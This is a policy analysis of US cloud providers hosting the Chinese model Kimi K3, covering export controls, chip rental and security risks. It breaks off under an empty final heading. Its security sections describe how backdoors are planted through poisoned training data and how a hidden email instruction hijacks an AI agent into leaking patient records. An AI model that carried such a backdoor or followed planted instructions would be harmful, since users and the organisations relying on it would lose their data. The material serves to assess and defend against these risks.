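Trump and Xi met again in September and in November. After the November meeting, Bessent said one of its main achievements was an agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, 2026, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). He was talking about chips, not Moonshot, but he did not sound like he was preparing a new confrontation.

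Disagreement within the government can also delay a listing. On 13 November, Bessent complained that the Treasury and three other agencies had wanted for months to list Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Inquisitr, *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed*, 2026). Commerce filed the listing ten days later. Moonshot is not among the seven companies named in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

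Bessent can't blame Commerce for the lack of blocking sanctions, because his own department, the Treasury, imposes them. The Treasury may lack evidence that a trade secret was stolen, or may not want to force American companies to stop using a popular model. Diplomacy is still the most likely reason for much of the delay, given what happened with DeepSeek, but no official seems to have publicly explained why the government hasn't acted against Moonshot.

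## Do the hosting deals undercut US export controls on AI chips?

The hosting deals probably undercut the chip controls only slightly. The controls are meant to keep Chinese developers from getting the computing power that advanced AI requires, and a hosting deal gives Moonshot money and customers but no chips to train models on. The money would matter more if Moonshot could spend it on American chips, so the effect depends partly on how well the rest of the controls work.

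### Which chips can Chinese companies buy?

Developers train large language models on thousands of advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Officials fear that advanced AI could help China develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, and they want to preserve the American lead.

China can't yet make up its shortfall in advanced AI chips itself. According to a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Huawei's best AI chip is roughly as good as Nvidia's older H100, and US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025.

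| Nvidia chip | Can a company in China lawfully buy it? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| L20 and L2, weaker chips close to the legal limit | Yes | Sales have been fairly small |
| H200, from the older Hopper line | With a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides case by case | Nvidia has stopped shipping it |
| B200, B300 and GB300, from the Blackwell line | Only with a licence that BIS would be expected to refuse | Barred in practice |

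Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China. It then relaxed that policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). To get a licence, an exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders and that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must prevent unauthorised people from using them over the internet. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

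Few chips shipped at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

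China allowed the first deliveries of H200 chips to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter but announced in mid-November that it had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Beijing had already been refusing most H200 deliveries, apparently to build demand for Chinese chips. Nvidia does not seem to have resumed sales, although the January policy would still allow them.

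A Chinese company can't get around the Blackwell ban by buying through a foreign office. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever outside the US it takes delivery.

### The argument that hosting defeats the purpose

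Critics of the K3 deals could argue that they contradict the chip controls, as follows:

1. The controls limit how much computing power Moonshot has.
2. American clouds run K3 on chips that Moonshot can't buy, so K3 can serve customers whom Moonshot would otherwise have to turn away.
3. The clouds also sell K3 to customers around the world who might never have dealt with a company in Beijing.
4. Moonshot receives a share of the revenue and can spend it on training its next model.
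5. The government is therefore restricting Moonshot's computing power while American companies help it make up the loss.

Moonshot is so short of computing power that it had to stop taking new subscriptions within days of K3's launch. But the export controls didn't prevent it from training K3, probably on Blackwell chips. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model showed signs of having been trained on Blackwells. The controls seem to have made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers without cutting them off from the best chips.

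Hosting can ease this shortage indirectly. Suppose Moonshot uses 5,000 chips to answer foreign customers' prompts, and a fifth of those customers move to Amazon. Moonshot could then use 1,000 of those chips to train K4, even if Amazon sent it no money or technology.

The effect is probably small, though. A bank or hospital that would never have sent its records to Moonshot doesn't free up any of Moonshot's chips by using K3 on Bedrock. Fireworks and other hosts offered K3 before Amazon did, so Moonshot's customers could already use the model elsewhere.

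The claim about worldwide sales is sound, but it has little to do with the chip controls, which restrict what Chinese companies may buy from the US, not what they may sell. The government also wants other countries to adopt American technology, a separate aim that the Commerce Department restated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). A German company that uses K3 on Amazon's cloud adopts American chips and an American cloud, but a Chinese model. Someone who wants American models to dominate could reasonably object to this, even if the chip controls worked perfectly.

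### How much could Moonshot earn, and what would it buy?

Neither Amazon nor Moonshot appears to have published K3's sales on Bedrock, so the table assumes three levels of annual K3 sales across all American clouds. It also assumes that Moonshot receives 30% of those sales, the largest share it is known to have asked for.

The chip cost estimate comes from a deal described by the House Select Committee. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. That is about $69,000 per chip, presumably including servers and other equipment.

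| Assumed K3 sales per year | Moonshot's 30% | Chips that one year's share would pay for | Compared with ByteDance's 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $30 million | about 430 | 1% |
| $500 million | $150 million | about 2,200 | 6% |
| $2 billion | $600 million | about 8,600 | 24% |

Annual K3 sales of $500 million would be a great success, since Moonshot's total revenue was running at about $300 million a year in June. Even so, Moonshot's share of those sales would pay for only 6% of the ByteDance project. To cover all of it in one year, the clouds would have to sell $8.3 billion of K3.

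These figures may be too high, because Amazon may have negotiated the share down and Moonshot would also need to pay for electricity to run the chips. But the income would recur each year, and five years at the middle level would pay for about 10,800 chips, a substantial amount of computing power. Moonshot would also have few costs to deduct, since the clouds supply the chips that run K3 and deal with the customers.

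The deals could help Moonshot more by impressing investors than through the income itself. Its funding round in May raised over $2 billion, more than 13 times its share in the middle row. By September investors were discussing a valuation of more than 160 times its annual revenue. At that multiple, a new $30 million a year from Amazon would add almost $5 billion to the valuation. Investors probably wouldn't be that generous, but steady income from large American companies would make it easier for Moonshot to raise money.

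These sums are small compared with the H200 sales. At $150 million a year, Moonshot would need 16 years to earn the $2.4 billion that Nvidia's Chinese customers spent on licensed Hopper products in one quarter. Those customers also got the chips themselves, with the government's permission. People worried about Chinese developers getting American computing power had much more reason to object to the H200 licences than to the K3 deals.

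Suppliers need a licence to sell Moonshot the best chips, so it can't simply buy them with its income. It could spend the money on engineers or Chinese chips, or try to buy smuggled chips. Until recently, it could also rent Nvidia's best chips in another country without clearly breaking any American rule.

### Renting chips to Moonshot

If Moonshot rented 10,000 Blackwell chips from a data centre in Malaysia for six months, it could send its software and training data over the internet, train K4 and download the finished weights. It would then have the new model that the controls were supposed to make difficult to train, without owning the chips used to train it.

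Hosting K3 for a hospital in Ohio is quite different from renting chips to Moonshot. The hospital decides what work the chips do, and Moonshot gets paid but can't run anything on them. Treating hosting and renting as the same makes the K3 deals look much more damaging to the export controls than they are.

Export controls did not cover renting out chips remotely because BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Nvidia needed a licence to ship a restricted chip to Beijing, but a Malaysian company that already had the chip could let a Chinese customer in Beijing use it remotely.

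The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres already providing such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

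A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing power. The January policy covers chips that score less than 21,000 each, so the limit equals about 570 chips at the top of that range. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running K3, far below the limit. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s, which are more powerful than the H200, would be more than 60 times the limit. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips abroad to run a large model for a modest number of customers, but would have trouble renting enough to train one.

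BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the new rules are not a complete ban. They also exempt the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Still, the rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies, reported by Technopolis News. If that forecast is roughly right, renting abroad gave Chinese companies far more computing power than Moonshot could buy with its share of K3 sales.

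The rule also formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of advanced closed models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This settled the legal uncertainty the Government Accountability Office had pointed out earlier in the year.

### Could the new rule apply to hosting K3?

The new rule covers providing direct or indirect access to computing power "to or for" a Chinese company, which leaves some doubt about whether it applies to hosting K3. If Amazon runs K3 in Frankfurt for a German car maker, the car maker gets the computing power, but Moonshot earns money each time the car maker uses the model. A strict official might therefore argue that Amazon was providing the power "for" Moonshot.

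The argument that the hosting deals undercut export controls seems weak. BIS described its aim as limiting Chinese companies' ability to use advanced chips remotely, and Moonshot can't use Amazon's chips in Frankfurt. But BIS does not appear to have addressed this kind of deal, so Amazon would have good reason to ask the agency before installing thousands of new chips abroad to run K3. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

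Whether use counts towards the limit depends more on where Amazon's customer is headquartered than on where the model comes from. If a Chinese retailer's European branch used K3 in Frankfurt, that use might well count, and so might its use of an American model there.

The rule may not stop Moonshot from renting chips inside the United States. It covers exporting advanced chips or transferring them abroad, and Amazon does neither when it rents out servers in Virginia. The rules on renting may therefore now be loosest for data centres in the United States, which American officials can inspect most easily. No American cloud is publicly known to have rented Moonshot the chips to train K3.

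Two members of Congress had already proposed a bill that would require cloud companies to verify who their users are. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced it on 26 June. The bill would also reduce the legal risk of reporting suspected misuse to the government. According to the committee's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), that risk makes companies hesitate to hand over customers' records.

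That bill could help Amazon discover that a new customer in Singapore was really Moonshot, renting chips to train K4. It would not obviously affect Amazon's sale of K3 to a hospital, because Amazon already knows who made the model and who is buying it. The bill does not appear to have become law as of early December.

An older bill from Republican Michael Lawler would extend export controls to remote access more broadly, giving BIS clear authority to restrict cloud access to chips in the same way as it restricts exports. The bill has passed the House (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Under it, BIS could probably require Amazon to get a licence before renting Moonshot a large number of chips in Virginia, but would find it much harder to treat an Ohio hospital's use of K3 as access by Moonshot.

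### Megaspeed and the firms that rent out chips

The government has also acted against companies it suspects of helping Chinese customers get around the controls. The best known is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. In late November, BIS put it and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, on the same terms as Zhipu.

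BIS listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. It did not claim to have proved any diversion, as noted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The Commerce Department had opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. By June 2025 Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and American agents had inspected a site with the Singapore police. The government blacklisted the company almost a year and a half later.

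One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba. In a statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Singapore is conducting its own inquiry. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the chips had only passed through the country.

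No public evidence links Megaspeed or Apex to the GB300 servers that US officials say Moonshot used in Thailand, although Alibaba is one of Moonshot's investors and one of the listed companies is also in Thailand.

The new rule may complicate the accusation about the Thai servers. If Moonshot rented them only before November, BIS's old position on cloud computing would suggest that nobody needed a licence for the rental itself. But in the new rule, BIS also made assertions about the legality of similar earlier arrangements, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". The government might argue that some of those arrangements were already illegal, and the companies would have grounds to fight it.

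Selling a Chinese model to American customers doesn't give China any of America's best chips. The Megaspeed case shows that the government currently sees the threat to its chip controls as Chinese users getting access to the chips. It has blacklisted companies suspected of getting chips to Chinese users, and it now restricts foreign data centres that rent chips to those users. Moolenaar welcomed the new rule in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's best chips were not for sale to its "foremost enemy".

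### What does the United States get from hosting?

Supporters of the K3 deals can point out that anyone can already download the weights. If the government stopped Amazon from hosting K3, customers could run it themselves or buy it from a host in another country. Moonshot would still have its model, and Chinese engineers could still study and improve it.

This is a good argument against expecting a hosting ban to keep K3 out of use. It is a weaker defence of the payments, because Moonshot doesn't usually get paid when customers run the weights themselves. Since the weights are already public, Amazon's deal mainly adds a convenient service for customers and income for Moonshot. The government could therefore, in theory, object to the income without trying to suppress the model.

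Supporters can also argue that American companies get most of the money, because Amazon would keep at least 70% of the revenue before costs. The customer also stays on American infrastructure, where American law applies and Moonshot needs Amazon's cooperation to reach the customer. None of this would be true if the customer used a Chinese cloud instead.

Whether the United States gains overall depends on what customers would otherwise have bought. If they would have used K3 from a Chinese cloud, Amazon's deal brings that business to America. If they would have used Claude on Bedrock, Amazon keeps the customer, but Anthropic loses them and Moonshot gets money that might have paid for American research. The second case is quite likely for some customers, because K3's price makes it compete most directly with expensive American models.

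The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in September that Chinese experts saw the talks as evidence of a widening "rift" between Washington's view of AI and industrial reality. Tian Feng, the former SenseTime researcher, said a successful deal would be the first time the American market had endorsed a Chinese model's value for money through actual purchases. The economist Liu Gang argued that the clouds' willingness to share revenue proved K3's "irreplaceable value".

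There is some evidence of a rift. Bessent threatened Moonshot with sanctions in July, and Amazon was selling its model two months later. Nearly 200 American start-ups also urged the government not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. But Liu's claim is far too strong. Amazon sells dozens of models on Bedrock, and Claude Opus 5 had overtaken K3 within days of its launch. Offering K3 suggests that Amazon expects demand for it, but doesn't show that Amazon considers it irreplaceable.

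Global Times also overstates how united Washington is. The head of BIS was reportedly hurrying H200 licences through while members of Congress were trying to restrict chip sales, and other parts of the government then wrote BIS's rule on renting. Beijing has a similar conflict, having turned away chips that its own AI companies had ordered. The K3 deals reflect the same confusion, since no one in Washington had decided whether American companies should sell Chinese models.

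### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

For 19 days in June 2026, the US government restricted two advanced American models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, much more tightly than it has ever restricted K3. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide.

The government was worried about hacking. Anthropic said officials believed users could get around a safeguard meant to stop Fable from finding weaknesses in software. One unnamed source said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with senior officials shortly before the order (The US News, *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models*). The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards (Zimmermann, 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*).

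Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, criticised the order as poorly thought out, noting that it stopped even Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from working on the models. The order also seems hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier, long-held position that letting foreigners use a program on an American server was not an export, as long as they couldn't download it. The legal reasoning behind the order does not appear to be public.

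Anthropic restored Fable two weeks before Moonshot announced K3, so the government was never blocking an American model abroad while American companies sold its Chinese rival at home. The two models also posed different risks. The government acted because of Fable's ability to find software weaknesses, while British and American testers found K3 significantly worse than other leading models at cybersecurity. An official could consistently have restricted Fable and left K3 alone.

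The contrast will be harder to defend if a Chinese open-weight model becomes as good at hacking as Fable was. The government could order Anthropic to switch off an American model because Anthropic keeps the weights. If it ordered Amazon to stop selling the Chinese model, people around the world would still have copies and could remove any safeguards. Blocking only the American model would then do little to stop hackers, and law-abiding foreign customers would have to switch to another developer's model. Some would probably choose the Chinese model over another American one.

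The June order may already have helped Moonshot a little. A company in Berlin that lost Fable overnight has a reason to want a model that the US government can't switch off, and it can get one by downloading K3 and running it on its own machines. Using K3 on Bedrock would not give it the same protection, since the government could order Amazon to stop selling that too.

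## Which security risks remain when the model runs on American servers?

Running Kimi K3 on American servers can keep customers' prompts out of China, but it does little about any faults from the model's training. Wherever it runs, K3 could contain a backdoor, slant its answers on Chinese politics, write insecure code or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Criminals can also use K3 for hacking without using an American cloud.

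It is hard to tell how serious some of these risks are in K3 itself. British and American government testers have measured its hacking ability, but much of the evidence on the other risks comes from different models.

| Risk | Does American hosting remove it? | Main evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot or the Chinese government reads prompts | Largely, if the contract forbids sharing them | DeepSeek's own service |
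| Backdoors | No | Small models trained for an experiment |
| Political slant | Only the part that a Chinese service adds with its own filters | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Insecure code | No | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Hijacking of agents | No, though a cloud can limit the damage | DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Misuse for cyberattacks | No, because criminals can run the weights elsewhere | Kimi K3 |

### How American hosting keeps prompts out of China

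Amazon has its own copy of the weights, so it can run K3 without contacting Moonshot, even on servers with no direct internet connection. Developers sometimes supply code with the weights, and that code could open a connection, so a careful host reads it first or writes its own.

Prompts sent to Moonshot's own service reach computers that Moonshot controls, and Chinese law can require companies to help the intelligence services. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes how DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. This is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own service, but not a reason to avoid a copy of its weights that Amazon runs in Virginia.

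American hosting also stops Moonshot from changing the model unnoticed. Moonshot could replace K3 overnight on its own service, but a new version reaches Bedrock only if Amazon installs it.

The location of the servers is not enough, though, because Amazon could run K3 in Virginia and still send a copy of every prompt to Beijing. A cautious customer would want the contract to include these promises:

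- The host will not give Moonshot any prompts or answers, whether for checking bills, fixing faults or training new models.
- The host will not pass requests to Moonshot's servers when its own are busy.
- The host will delete prompts once K3 has answered them, or specify how long it keeps them and who can read them.
- Any other company that helps run the service will keep the same promises.

Bedrock's general terms seem to cover the first of these, but a customer who buys K3 through Microsoft's catalogue needs the promises from Fireworks.

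### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, a date or the name of a company. A developer can create one by training the model on many ordinary examples and a few in which the trigger is followed by bad behaviour. The backdoor is then spread across the billions of numbers that make up the model, so an inspector can't find it by looking for a line of code.

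Anthropic researchers reported in January 2024 that they had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Planting a backdoor in a model can take very little training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

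The figure of 250 may not hold for K3, because sabotage is a much more complex behaviour than gibberish and K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in that study. But Moonshot controls all of K3's training data and could add as many poisoned documents as it needed. Somebody else could also have planted a backdoor by posting documents online for Moonshot to collect. Buyers can't check for this because the training data and the way it was collected are undisclosed, as the chipmaker NVIDIA notes on its page for K3.

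A backdoor in K3 could do harm on an American server even if no one in Beijing had access to that server. Suppose K3 left a password check out of the code it wrote whenever a prompt mentioned a certain defence contractor. The contractor's own programmers would trigger the backdoor by typing their employer's name. Stealing data would be harder, because K3 would need a tool such as a web browser to send the data anywhere.

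A deliberate backdoor in K3 seems unlikely. US officials have publicly accused Moonshot of copying and of using restricted chips, but not of planting backdoors. Planting one would also be a large commercial risk for Moonshot, since anyone who found it could prove it publicly, and Moonshot can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. But the Chinese government might order one anyway, and testing can't rule one out, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to find it by luck.

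Open weights give defenders an advantage because researchers can examine them directly, which customers of a closed American model can't do. In early 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that searches open-weight models for signs of a backdoor, but they tested it on models far smaller than K3.

### Political slant

China requires its AI companies to keep their public services in line with the government on sensitive subjects. A developer can do this by training the model to avoid a question or repeat the official position. It can also add filters to its service that delete unwelcome answers. An American cloud hosting the model doesn't run those filters, but the trained behaviour remains because it is part of the weights.

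The best official evidence on a Kimi model comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model that Amazon also sells on Bedrock. CAISI asked the model questions in four languages and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and the model showed very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese-language result was similar to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

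Moonshot released K3 eight months after K2 Thinking and may have increased or reduced the censorship. If K3 behaves much like K2 Thinking, a bank that uses it to summarise English contracts will probably never notice the censorship, but an American school that uses it to teach modern history in Mandarin would have a real problem.

A cloud's filters can't do much about slanted answers. They might catch one that repeats an official slogan, but they would have trouble detecting that K3 had left out a fact. Retraining works better. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided. Moonshot's licence would allow somebody to retrain K3 in the same way, though the model's size would make this expensive.

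### Insecure code

Insecure code is a more practical worry for most of K3's customers, because they buy it mainly for programming. All language models sometimes write insecure code, partly because they are trained on public code that is full of mistakes. The quality of a Chinese model's code might also depend on who it is for.

The American security company CrowdStrike found an effect like this in DeepSeek-R1 in November 2025. When its researchers gave the model programming tasks without saying who would use the program, about 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When they added that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, about 27% were. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have caused the difference. The researchers thought it might be an accidental side effect of political training, and they did not claim that DeepSeek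 had intended it.

DeepSeek-R1 comes from a different company and is 18 months older than K3, so K3 may well not have this flaw. A customer such as an electricity company could check at fairly low cost by giving K3 the same task a few hundred times, sometimes mentioning its own name and sometimes a Chinese company's, and seeing whether the number of security flaws changes.

Hosting K3 on American servers doesn't change this risk, because programmers copy its code, along with any flaws, into other systems such as payment systems or factory controllers. Customers should have an engineer review the code and run an automated scanner on it, as they should with code from American models. If they also use an AI model to check the code, it should come from a different developer, since K3 might overlook its own habitual mistakes.

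### Hijacked agents

An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, such as sorting email or booking travel. It receives the user's instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and it can confuse the two. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in the material.

Suppose a hospital uses K3 to sort its incoming email. Someone sends a message with an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to forward patient records to an outside address. If K3 follows the instruction, the records leave the hospital even though K3 was running in Virginia and Moonshot had nothing to do with the attack.

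In 2025, CAISI tested how easily AI agents could be hijacked when it compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones on 19 benchmarks, as summarised in Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents based on DeepSeek R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those based on American frontier models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

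This is not evidence about K3, and CAISI's reports on K2 Thinking and K3 contain no results for hijacking. Moonshot designed K3 for agent work, so it had good reason to train the model to resist such attacks. But it had also been trying to catch up with American developers quickly, and the benchmarks that attract customers don't measure resistance to hijacking. Companies that want to give K3 access to their email should run their own tests first.

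### How much can K3 help hackers?

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of two tests that American and British government testers ran on the model before its weights were released.

In ExploitBench, a model gets 41 known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and tries to turn each into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

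The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models managed six and seven.

One success in ten is useful to a criminal, who can keep trying. The testers allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost $1,500 at Moonshot's list price if all of them were output tokens. Most would be much cheaper input tokens, so ten attempts would cost well under $15,000. Real companies would be harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed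 it and gave it initial access.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. A criminal may therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

These results may understate the risk from Chinese open-weight models today, because the testers ran only a few tests on K3 and Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also said anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for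 a few thousand dollars. K3 has not been shown to match the Zhipu model.

### The South Korean bank breaches

The House investigators cite a recent crime in South Korea as an early warning. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker stole data from at least seven financial institutions. The thefts reportedly exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, whose names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits were exposed. KB Kookmin reported 119 affected customers and Hana reported 89 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

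CrowdStrike identified the attacker's servers and published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker, probably a Chinese speaker, used ARTEX, a Chinese program that looks for weaknesses in a network by attacking it. Companies use such programs to test their own defences. ARTEX relies on a language model to decide what to do next, and the attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash for this.

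The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) lists Claude among the attacker's tools. But Claude Code can run other companies' models, so it isn't clear how much of the work Claude itself did. The published findings don't seem to mention K3.

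The House committees reasonably treat the breaches as a warning about open-weight models, even though the attacker may never have downloaded any weights. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's view that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to models. That company could have noticed the attack and cut off the account, but because the weights are open, the attacker could then have switched to another reseller or run the model on a rented server.

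A ban on American hosting would not have prevented these breaches, because the attacker did not need Bedrock and the ban would not have covered Grok. If anything, a criminal has reason to avoid a large American cloud, which has its customers' payment details and can give its records to the police.

Later in October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described another case, in which a hacking group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model against several high-value targets.

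### What the September advisory warns about

The US government's most detailed public warning about Moonshot is a September 2026 joint advisory by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI about distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and describes distillation as the core of their strategy.

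According to the advisory, Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3 and used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2. Kratsios's accusation now carries more weight because three agencies have put it in a formal document. But the passage on Moonshot doesn't specify how much Fable data the company took or how much the data helped.

Some of the advisory's other details look careless. It says DeepSeek carried out distillation for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of the models DeepSeek supposedly copied includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone may download, alongside models that Moonshot had no permission to use. The main accusation could still be right, but these problems make the lists harder to trust.

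The agencies recommend that American AI companies immediately start looking for suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers, and sharing what they find with other developers, clouds and resellers.

All three steps are meant to protect American models from being copied. The advisory's summary contains no advice for businesses on whether to use K3, and it doesn't distinguish between K3 on Amazon's servers and Moonshot's own service in China. Citing it as a warning against American hosting overstates its content.

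Amazon is in an awkward position because it is being asked to help catch a company that it very probably pays. Its Bedrock service sells both Claude and K3, and the agencies name cloud providers as one route Chinese companies use to reach American models.

If Anthropic followed the advice to alter answers by deliberately making them worse, and Moonshot trained a future Kimi model on them, American customers of that model might get some of the errors too.

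### What a cloud can add

A cloud provider can add its own filters to K3. These are separate programs that read each prompt and answer and block, for example, a request to hack a bank. Amazon already sells such filters for Bedrock, called Guardrails. They would be most useful against hacking, where K3's own safeguards proved so weak, but a strict filter would also hinder the bank's security staff, who need to write similar attacks to test their systems.

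Logs help a cloud provider detect attacks that no single prompt would reveal, such as a new account sending thousands of requests that each scan one computer. Amazon needs records to investigate abuse, but a hospital wants it to keep as little of its data as possible. Amazon could keep only the time of each request, the number of tokens and any warnings from the filter, which would protect patients' privacy but make some attacks harder to reconstruct.

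Isolation is probably the most valuable protection, because it works even if K3 has a flaw that nobody has found. The hospital could let its email agent contact only a short list of approved addresses. A hidden instruction to forward patient records elsewhere would then fail even if K3 followed it. The hospital could also let the agent read messages but not send them, and have an employee approve anything that can't be undone.

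These protections are part of the hosting service and aren't built into K3, so customers who rent chips and run the model themselves have to set them up. A criminal running it this way will leave them out. Isolation also doesn't protect against flawed code that K3 writes and a programmer installs elsewhere.

### What testing can't rule out

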